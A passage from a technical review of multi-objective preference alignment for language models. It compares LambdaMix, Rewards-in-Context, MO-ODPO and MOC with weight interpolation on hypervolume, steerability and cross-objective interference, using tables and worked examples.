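Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, tested that trade-off. Their method, LambdaMix, freezes the base model and trains one LoRA adapter per reward with GRPO. It mixes the products of the adapters' factors rather than the factors themselves, so there are no cross terms. For each prompt, the mixed model generates eight answers, and both reward functions score all of them. Any adapter with a non-zero share in the mixture receives part of the gradient, so it can learn from both rewards.

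They used three tasks:

- Answering prompts helpfully without harmful content, with 1,354 test prompts scored by reward models.
- Solving school maths problems while obeying two extra instructions, such as a 40-word limit or a ban on commas, with 300 test problems.
- Rewriting synthetic online comments to hide clues about the writer's age, job or other attributes while keeping the wording, with 111 test comments.

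Karouzos and Aletras did include separately trained adapters, one trained on each reward alone, and interpolated between the two at 11 settings. The pair has as many parameters as LambdaMix and received twice as much training (64,000 answers against 32,000). Karouzos and Aletras also trained adapters directly at five preferences (scalarized training) and a single adapter with the preference in its prompt. The table gives hypervolumes; higher is better.

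| Task | Base model | LambdaMix | Interpolated specialists | Five trained directly | Preference in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, harmlessness | Olmo 3 7B | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| | Qwen3-4B | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| | Qwen3.6-27B | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Maths, instructions | Olmo 3 7B | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
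| | Qwen3-4B | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| | Qwen3.6-27B | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| Rewriting | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| | Qwen3.6-27B | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.35 |

LambdaMix beat interpolated specialists in nine of ten cases, but the first row is doubtful. Olmo's interpolated models became steadily more helpful from one end of the line to the other, by 2.95 points in all, so the specialists at the two ends must be 2.95 points apart. Those two should be among the five specialists in the next column, but all five are within 0.53 points of each other. The two columns can't describe the same adapters in that row unless merging changed their scale.

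Joint training wasn't always best either. HoE, which trains a router to choose among separately trained adapters and their merged midpoint, had a higher hypervolume than LambdaMix on both of Olmo's tasks.

### Quality or steerability

A low hypervolume can mean that a model makes poor compromises between objectives or that it barely responds to the preference. For Qwen3.5-9B, the range of each score over the 11 settings helps distinguish these cases. A reversal is a step that raises an objective's weight but lowers its score.

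| | LambdaMix | Interpolated specialists | Preference in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of helpfulness | 1.93 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Range of harmlessness | 1.98 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| Range of maths accuracy (points) | 28.7 | 26.3 | 2.7 |
| Range of instruction compliance (points) | 11.0 | 18.8 | 2.0 |
| Reversals in 40 steps | 3 | 6 | 11 |

The prompted model's main weakness is steerability. With equal weights it scored 5.38 for helpfulness and 8.16 for harmlessness, not far below LambdaMix's 5.59 and 8.49, but its scores barely changed with other preferences. Over all four base models and the first two tasks, it had 65 reversals in 160 steps, compared with 9 for LambdaMix. If the preference setting had no effect, random variation would produce about 80.

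In the maths task, the interpolated specialists responded to the coefficient about as much as LambdaMix did, and much more on Qwen3.6-27B, where their accuracy ranged over 75 points against LambdaMix's 48. But their hypervolume was lower, so their compromises were worse.

In the helpfulness task, the interpolated models covered a narrow range of scores, and some scores moved in the wrong direction. The narrow range comes from the specialists. The five directly trained Qwen3.5-9B models covered only 0.45 points of helpfulness, and interpolating between such similar models is unlikely to cover much more. Some of the reversals also occurred because the preferences conflict so little, since small random differences can reverse a score that hardly changes.

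Task arithmetic, another of Karouzos and Aletras's baselines, suggests one cause of the lower quality. It adds the two specialists' updates with coefficients that need not sum to one. They tried all 25 pairs of coefficients from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. With Qwen3.5-9B, one pair scored highest on both helpfulness and harmlessness, beating both specialists and the three ordinary interpolations among the 25. Its coefficients therefore can't sum to one, and both were probably close to full strength. An equal average halves each update, which loses some of what the specialists learned when the two updates are compatible. Joint training avoids this because each adapter learns how large its update must be to work at half strength. But restoring the strength raised the hypervolume only from 0.74 to 0.76, so most of LambdaMix's lead must come from something else.

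### How much joint training explains

The table of hypervolumes shows that Qwen models trained directly for each compromise mostly did not do much better than interpolated ones, which suggests that poor intermediate models are not the whole problem. The comparison slightly favors interpolation, because 11 settings can cover slightly more area than five, but there is no sign of a collapse between the specialists.

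LambdaMix also beat the directly trained models at the preferences they were trained for. With the two rewards weighted equally on Qwen3.5-9B, the better of the two adapters trained only for that compromise scored 5.04 and 7.75, below LambdaMix on both rewards. With 40% of the weight on helpfulness, LambdaMix scored higher on each reward than any baseline at any setting, including specialists trained for that reward alone. A specialist at its optimum could not score lower on its own reward than a model of the same capacity. Either the specialists needed more training or different settings, or LambdaMix benefited from having two adapters, which gave it twice as many trainable parameters as each specialist.

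An ablation on Qwen3.5-9B helps separate these effects. Karouzos and Aletras kept LambdaMix's two adapters but fixed the mixture, the reward weights or both at 50/50 during training. They then tested every version at the same 11 mixtures.

| What varied in training | Hypervolume, helpfulness task | Range of helpfulness | Hypervolume, maths task | Range of accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
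| Mixture and reward weights | 0.87 | 1.93 | 0.81 | 28.7 |
| Mixture only | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.66 | 5.0 |
| Reward weights only | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.63 | 1.7 |
| Neither | 0.82 | 0.12 | not tested | not tested |

In the helpfulness task, two adapters trained for a single compromise had a hypervolume of 0.82, compared with 0.74 for the interpolated specialists. They therefore achieved more than half of LambdaMix's lead over the specialists without any variation in the preference. The maths task is better evidence for joint training, because only the full method beat the interpolated specialists (0.69), while the partial versions did slightly worse.

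The second row also shows that evaluating the interior of the line during training is not enough. Training must also optimize each mixture for the compromise that matches it. When only the mixture varies, training optimizes every mixture for the same compromise. The adapters learn to produce that compromise whatever the mixture, so the setting has almost no effect.

The other baselines are less informative. The method most similar to LambdaMix is the parameter version of Conditional Language Policy, but Karouzos and Aletras tested only the prompt version. They did test Panacea, another jointly trained method, which puts the preference into a few directions of an adapter. Its hypervolume on the helpfulness task with Qwen3.5-9B was 0.69, the same as the untrained base model's to two decimal places. Panacea may have learned very little under the shared training settings, so this result is weak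 evidence of how well it can perform. Karouzos and Aletras report no repeated training runs for any method.

### How the rewards are scaled

LambdaMix applies the requested weights to standardized rewards. For each group of eight answers to a prompt, it subtracts the mean of each reward and divides by its standard deviation. If the answers differ by several points in helpfulness but only a tenth of a point in harmlessness, standardizing makes both differences equally large. This gives "half helpful, half harmless" a definite scale, but the scale changes from prompt to prompt and as the model learns. It can also give small differences in one reward too much influence.

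Standardization improved the hypervolume for all four base models on the helpfulness task, two of four on maths and neither of the two on rewriting. Without standardization, LambdaMix scored 0.44 on rewriting with Qwen3.5-9B, overtaking the interpolated specialists' 0.42. Five of the 11 preferences on Qwen3.6-27B produced identical scores with standardization.

Scores that are well ordered on average can still reverse for a single user. Karouzos and Aletras print LambdaMix's answers to a question about manipulation in marketing. With full weight on harmlessness, the model declined and offered ethical strategies instead. At equal weights, it explained false scarcity, with a warning. With full weight on helpfulness, it explained how an inflated original price makes a discount look better. Across the three answers, the helpfulness score rose from 4.7 to 5.7 to 8.0, but the harmlessness score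 fell from 10.6 to 5.8 and then rose to 7.8.

### How densely training must cover the line

LambdaMix trains on fewer intermediate preferences than its description suggests. Training cycles through four preferences: the two pure ends, an equal split, and a random draw made once, before training. All four start at 50/50 and spread out. Karouzos and Aletras's formula makes the two end preferences more than 99% pure by step 40 of 500. For the rest of training, about half of the updates therefore train one adapter on one reward, much as specialist training does. A quarter use the equal split, and the remaining quarter follow the random draw as it drifts towards one end. The smooth results at 11 settings show that so few intermediate preferences can be enough, at least with these models.

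Liu and colleagues prove a bound that applies to this kind of gap. Their model takes a risk level α instead of a preference between rewards. Training at α = 0.05 raises the average reward of the worst 5% of answers to each prompt, while α = 1 gives the ordinary average. Suppose the model is within ε of the best possible value at a series of training levels no more than h apart. If neither its own value nor the best possible value can change faster than a constant L, then at any level in between

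shortfall ≤ ε + 2Lh.

Moving away from the nearest training level can raise the best possible value by at most Lh and lower the model's own value by at most Lh, which gives the second term. The same reasoning applies to preference weights. Two separate specialists form a grid with only its endpoints, so h = 1 and the bound rules out very little. Adding the midpoint halves h. The bound is useful only if L is small, and L was too large for the interpolated cheetah policies because their returns changed sharply.

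LambdaMix fixes λ = μ and lets the adapters adapt to it, whereas Liu and colleagues use a small gating network that learns which mixture of updates to use for each risk level α. They do this because the risk level has a nonlinear effect on training, especially when it is small. They report that conditioning through parameters gave more reliable control than describing the risk level in words. A single conditioned model came close to models trained for individual risk levels, and it remained steerable at unseen levels within its training range. This supports mixing jointly trained parameters, but it does not test compromises between objectives because there is only one reward. The main experiments also used a very small language model, Pythia-70M, with further tests on models of 2.8 and 8 billion parameters.

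### What joint training costs

For a fixed pair of rewards, joint training requires less training than interpolation. LambdaMix needed one run and 32,000 answers. The specialists needed two runs, and the directly trained set needed five runs and 160,000 answers. Once a user has chosen a preference, a developer can merge the mixed adapters into the base model, so answering takes no more compute than with a rewarded soup. The prompted model needed the same amount of training as LambdaMix and half the storage.

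The disadvantage is that every reward must be available from the start, because each answer needs a score on all of them. A developer without the reward models or data can still interpolate between specialists that other people trained, but can't train them jointly. Adding an objective also means retraining the whole set, since the existing adapters weren't trained to be mixed with the new one. Personalized Soups, by contrast, needed only two new specialists to add two styles. Retraining would also change the model's behaviour for users who don't care about the new objective, so the developer would have to test the old preferences again.

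The extra computation need not be large. Adding a third specialist would take another 32,000 answers, and so would a new joint run if the same budget were enough for three rewards. It may not be enough, because a joint run has many more preferences to cover with each added reward. In steps of 0.1, there are 11 preferences between two rewards, 66 among three and 286 among four. Karouzos and Aletras tested only two rewards at a time.

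## Policies that read the preference in the prompt

Joint training still requires a new mixture of weights for each preference. A developer can avoid this by writing the preference into the prompt and giving every user the same model. With interpolation, changing λ changes the weights in every layer where the specialists differ, whether or not the result is useful. A preference in the prompt only adds a few tokens, and their effect depends entirely on training. Nothing in the network's design guarantees that a preference of 0.7 will produce behavior between that of 0.6 and 0.8, or that the number will have any effect.

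In earlier comparisons, the prompted baseline in Personalized Soups did about as well as the merged models, but the prompted adapters in the LambdaMix tests hardly responded to the preference.

### Requesting scores instead of weights

*Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early method of this kind that used only supervised fine-tuning. It scored every answer in a dataset with each reward model, wrote the scores into the prompt, and trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to reproduce each answer from its prompt and scores. The model learned from bad answers as well as good ones, so a developer can request a better answer by writing higher scores.

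Users state weights rather than scores, so the method needs a rule for converting the weights into scores. The table compares two rules for two rewards, with scores scaled from 0 (the lowest in the training data) to 1 (the highest).

| Weight on first reward | Scores requested, linear rule | Scores requested, Yang and colleagues' rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.8, 0.2 | 1, 0.4 |
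| 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

At equal weights, the linear rule sets reward targets that match a mediocre answer, and the training data contain many such answers. The other rule sets the target to the maximum for any reward with at least an equal share of the weight and lowers only the other targets. It gave better results in the experiments.

However, few answers in the data score highly on both rewards, so the model has little to imitate when a prompt requests (1, 1). Yang and colleagues therefore had the model answer 20,000 prompts with ambitious target scores. They discarded answers below the 70th percentile on every reward and trained on the rest, along with original examples that passed the same filter. One or two rounds of this improved the front.

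The method beat both rewarded soups and scalarized training on two pairs of assistant rewards and two pairs of summary rewards. It took 153 GPU hours, compared with 623 for the soup's two specialists and 1,477 for five scalarized models. Most of the reduction probably comes from replacing reinforcement learning with supervised training, rather than from putting the preference in the prompt. On the assistant rewards, the scalarized models also consistently beat the soups, which is further evidence that the interpolation path is dominated.

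### Training on sampled weights

Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, replaced imitation with preference training on the model's own answers. Each step of their method, MO-ODPO, works as follows:

1. Draw a weight for each reward, rounded to one decimal place.
2. Put the weights before the query, as in "Helpfulness: 0.8, Harmlessness: 0.2".
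3. Have the model write two answers.
4. Score both answers on every reward, without showing the reward models the weights, and compute each answer's weighted sum.
5. Treat the answer with the higher sum as the preferred one and update the model with DPO.

Suppose one answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness, and the other scores 0.4 and 0.7. With 80% of the weight on helpfulness, the first answer wins by 0.78 to 0.46. With 20%, the second wins by 0.64 to 0.42. Which answer is better therefore depends on the prefix, and the model can learn both rankings only by using the prefix. If one answer were better on both rewards, it would win whatever the weights, so the pair would train the model to write better answers but not to follow the preference.

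The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter α. At α = 1, every split between two rewards is equally likely. Lowering α makes extreme splits more likely, and raising it makes nearly equal splits more likely.

Gupta and colleagues tested two sizes of PaLM 2, a Google language model from 2023, on two tasks. The first was answering the Anthropic-HH prompts, with rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. The second was summarizing Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, with one reward for overall quality and another for whether the post supports the summary. They compared MO-ODPO with four alternatives: Rewards-in-Context, a prompted policy trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, rewarded soups, and soups of specialists trained with online DPO. They trained MO-ODPO for two passes over the data and each specialist for one, so the total training was similar.

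On both tasks and at both sizes, MO-ODPO's front dominated every other front except that of the online DPO soups. The comparison with these soups is the most informative because both methods used the same training algorithm. The online DPO specialists achieved the highest score on each reward, and the soups between them covered a wide range and followed the coefficient well, so they would suit users near the extremes better. MO-ODPO gave better compromises and would suit users in the middle better. The results appear only as plots, so it is hard to tell how large either advantage is.

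Gupta and colleagues judged steerability by how evenly the scores for 11 settings spread along the front. They also had Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a larger Google model, compare 1,000 answers from MO-ODPO with answers from each alternative at weights of 80/20 and 20/80. A method won on a prompt if it did better on one objective and at least tied on the other, with each objective judged at the weighting that favoured it. MO-ODPO won more often than every alternative, by 3% to 15%, with the smallest lead over the other prompted policy.

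This second test measures steerability and quality together, so a policy that ignored the weights could still win by writing better answers. The test also can't show what happens at weightings between 20/80 and 80/20.

In one of the paper's sample prompts, a user asks how to get a job as a bank teller with a fake identity. With 80% of the weight on helpfulness, MO-ODPO advised against it and listed the risks. With 20%, it refused and mentioned a fine or prison. The policy trained with ordinary reinforcement learning went from suggesting a fake résumé to refusing. MO-ODPO's answers may be better, but they changed less when the weight on helpfulness changed.

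### Ignoring the weight or switching between extremes

A prompted policy can lose surprisingly little reward by ignoring the preference. Suppose a policy has one adjustable number θ, and the rewards are

R₁ = −θ² and R₂ = −(θ − 1)².

The best θ for a user with preference weight μ is μ itself, and any other θ lowers the weighted reward by (θ − μ)². If every μ from 0 to 1 is equally likely, a policy fixed at θ = 0 loses 0.333 on average, and one fixed at 0.5 loses 0.083. Changing the fixed θ from 0 to 0.5 therefore removes three quarters of the loss, and matching θ to each user's preference removes only the remaining quarter.

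Gupta and colleagues saw something similar on TL;DR. After one pass over the data, MO-ODPO already scored well, but the results for its 11 settings were close together, and further training spread them out considerably. The prompted adapters in the LambdaMix tests may have stopped at an earlier stage of the same process. Longer training might have helped, but Karouzos and Aletras did not test this.

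The choice of α also affects how much the policy gains by following the preference. In the example, the loss from staying at θ = 0.5 equals the variance of the sampled weights, which is

1 / (4(2α + 1)).

This is 0.083 at α = 1 but 0.023 at α = 5, because most sampled users then want nearly the same thing. On TL;DR, a higher α did make the policy less steerable, and its answers clustered around a single point on the front.

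On Anthropic-HH, a lower α caused the problem instead. The policy could write helpful answers or harmless ones but could not balance the two. It responded to the weight only by switching between them, so a user who moved from 60/40 to 80/20 might see no change.

A small penalty for leaving the reference model can explain such a switch. Gupta and colleagues set the penalty's strength β to 0.01 and scaled the rewards to run roughly from 0 to 1. Under the optimal-policy formula in the section on multi-objective decoding, a lead of 0.05 in weighted reward multiplies an answer's odds by e⁵, or about 148. If the model can only comply or refuse, the best policy flips almost completely when the weights cross a threshold. A smoother response requires a third kind of answer that does fairly well on both rewards, such as one that explains the risks. Middle weights favour such answers, but training with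 a low α rarely samples those weights. This explanation is a conjecture, since Gupta and colleagues did not test the cause of the collapse.

Gupta and colleagues note that the Conditional Language Policy work had already warned of collapse in prompted policies, and they say a suitable α easily prevents it. But the best α was 1 for Anthropic-HH and 0.7 for TL;DR, and the direction in which changing α did harm also differed, so a developer would have to check the middle of the range for each new task.

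### One model against rewarded soups

*One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest numbers on how prompted policies and soups respond to the preference. Its method, MOC, puts the preference weights in the prompt and trains with PPO on 11 preferences, from 0/100 to 100/0. Besides increasing the weighted reward, training aims to bring the model's average rewards close to the preference weights. At 70/30, for example, average rewards of 0.9 and 0.1 would incur a penalty that pushes the first down and the second up.

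They compared MOC with rewarded soups, Rewards-in-Context and five scalarized models on two pairs of rewards, humor with helpfulness and harmlessness with helpfulness. The table averages results over both pairs. Order is Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that equals 1 when the trade-offs are in the requested order. Spread is the average distance between the scores of two settings.

| Method | Order | Hypervolume | Spread |
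|---|---|---|---|
| MOC | 1.00 | 12.2 | 1.52 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 0.85 | 8.0 | 1.31 |
| Scalarized training | 1.00 | 7.9 | 1.08 |
| Rewarded soup | 0.98 | 7.5 | 1.01 |

The soups followed the requested order better than Rewards-in-Context did. For humor and helpfulness, the soups had no pairs of settings out of order, while the tau of 0.78 for Rewards-in-Context implies that six of its 55 pairs were. But the soups covered the narrowest range, probably because their specialists were not far apart in reward.

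MOC did best on every measure, but conditioning alone is unlikely to explain its lead. On humor and helpfulness, its hypervolume was 14.2, about twice the 6.8 of the models trained separately for five preferences. A prompted model has no more capacity than a model trained for one preference, so MOC probably also benefited from better training. The spread for scalarized training isn't directly comparable with the others because it comes from five settings instead of 11.

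The order score reflects the balance between the two rewards but not their level, because He and colleagues rank each pair of rewards by its angle from a fixed reference point. A method whose middle settings did badly on both rewards could still score 1.

He et al. also tested MOC on four random sets of preferences it had not trained on, and found no obvious decline. This was an easy test, because MOC had trained at every tenth from 0 to 1 and so no new preference was more than 0.05 from a familiar one. MO-ODPO was tested on the same tenths it had trained on. A harder test would leave out everything between 30/70 and 70/30 during training and then request 50/50. The switching on Anthropic-HH suggests that a prompted policy could fail this test, since the policy there had trained mostly on extreme weights and could not produce a balance. A plain soup always has to produce intermediate preferences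 without having trained on them.

### Favouring the easier reward

A policy can also follow the prompt exactly and still neglect one reward, because the weighted sum favours whichever reward is easier to earn. He et al. show this with a small game in which a fisherman either fishes or gathers wood. They trained a separate agent on the weighted sum for each of nine preferences, and one reward often dominated.

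Suppose an hour's work yields either two fish or one load of wood, and a user puts 60% of the weight on wood. An hour of fishing is then worth 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 and an hour of gathering wood 0.6, so the best policy fishes all day. It switches entirely to wood once the weight on wood passes two thirds. This suits a user who wants the highest weighted sum, but not one who said "60% wood" and expected some of each. MOC's agent followed the requested balance much better, because MOC's second objective penalizes lopsided results.

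In language models, the effect can even make one objective worse than it was earlier in training. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, trained several small models on combinations of accuracy, conciseness and clarity, using nine existing ways of combining the rewards and one of their own. On MATH-500, 19 of 30 runs showed interference, meaning that one objective fell well below its peak while another improved. In all 19, the objective that fell was accuracy.

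With a plain weighted sum, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B fell from a peak of about 0.50 to 0.36. The same model trained on accuracy alone ended at 0.54, so instability in reinforcement learning explains only part of the fall. In a summarization test, the summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4. Their coverage of the article fell from 0.24 to 0.05, while their faithfulness rose because summaries with almost no content contain few errors.

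Lu and Jiang explain such declines with a covariance law. Let s be an answer's weighted score and r its score on one objective. A small training step of size η multiplies each answer's probability by exp(ηs) and then rescales. For small η, this is close to multiplying by 1 + η(s − s̄), where s̄ is the average score. The average of r therefore changes by about

η · Cov(r, s),

averaged over prompts. An objective improves if answers with a high weighted score also tend to do well on that objective, and declines if they tend to do badly. The relevant answers are those the current model gives, so the sign can change during training.

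Suppose a model is equally likely to write a long solution or a short one to a maths problem.

| | Accuracy | Conciseness | Sum at equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long solution | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.40 |
| Short solution | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 |

With equal weights, the covariance between accuracy and the weighted sum is −0.0125. Training favours the short solution, so accuracy falls even though it has half the weight. Accuracy rises only when its weight exceeds 78%, because the two solutions differ by 0.7 in conciseness but only 0.2 in accuracy. Putting rewards on the same 0 to 1 scale doesn't solve this, because the effect depends on how much each reward varies among the model's own answers.

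The law explains some of the measured declines but not others. In an instruction-following test, helpfulness had a negative covariance on 42% of training prompts, and helpfulness fell slightly. But accuracy on MATH-500 dropped sharply from its peak even though its covariance was negative on fewer than 1% of prompts. Lu and Jiang attribute this to the law covering only a single small step. The results also depended heavily on the model. With Qwen3-1.7B, only the plain weighted sum caused interference.

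The proposed remedy, COVER, raises an objective's weight whenever its covariance falls below a target. In the most effective version, accuracy received 74% of the weight and ended at 0.44 instead of 0.36. This works when the developer chooses the weights, but a prompted policy is supposed to use the user's. The developer could keep the user's weight in the prompt and train with a different one, much as a soup may need a λ that differs from μ.

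An older result also suggests that a weak response to the preference weights can come from the training objective. *Unified Preference Optimization* (Badrinath, Agarwal and Xu, 2024) trained separate copies of LLaMA-13B with different weights on safety and readability, then correlated each weight with the score it was meant to raise. The correlations for safety and readability were 0.53 and −0.24 with a version of PPO that learns from stored answers, 0.11 and 0.00 with DRO-V, and 0.48 and 0.75 with the paper's own method. None of these models had a preference in its prompt, but MO-ODPO and most other prompted policies train on the same kind of weighted sum. If separately trained models barely respond to the weights, a single prompted model trained the same way is unlikely to do better.

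### Comparing the failures with those of interpolation

Only some of the evidence supports the generalization that interpolation always changes the model and may damage it, while a prompted policy stays competent but may not respond to the preference. Averaging ruined the running cheetah's policy and the mixtures of Qwen2.5 with the coding model derived from it. Prompted policies avoid that danger because they are run and scored at intermediate preferences during training. In the LambdaMix maths test, the interpolated models responded to the setting far more than the prompted model did.

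Changing the weights does not necessarily change the preference. At some values of λ, the cheetah ran much worse, but its balance between speed and effort hardly changed. Qwen3's answers barely got longer over the first part of the interpolation between its two models. In He and colleagues' tests, both prompted policies covered a wider range than the soups.

A prompted policy isn't always competent either. If training on a weighted sum of rewards produces four-token summaries, which are useless to almost anyone, putting the weights in the prompt won't prevent that. Interpolation has an advantage because each specialist trains on one reward, so the easier reward can't crowd out the harder one during training. Lu and Jiang did not test whether the harder skill would survive averaging.

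Whether a policy responds to the preference in its prompt also depends heavily on training. MO-ODPO became more steerable after another pass over the data, and changing α could make it collapse. Some models, though, need no special training to follow a preference described in the prompt. In experiments with five personality traits, describing the traits in the prompt controlled Llama 3.1's interview answers better than merging did.

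With weight interpolation, setting λ to 0 or 1 returns a specialist that the developer has already tested, even if the models in between behave badly. A prompted policy has no such fallback, because if it collapses to the same compromise for every preference, users with extreme preferences are affected most.

Prompting is more convenient in everyday use. Gupta and colleagues point out that a soup requires merging the weights again for each new preference, which takes a lot of computation if every query has a different one. A prompted model can answer users with different preferences in the same batch. But the setting is then part of the prompt text, and Yang and colleagues warn that malicious users could write in harmful target scores. With interpolation, the developer can prevent users from changing λ.
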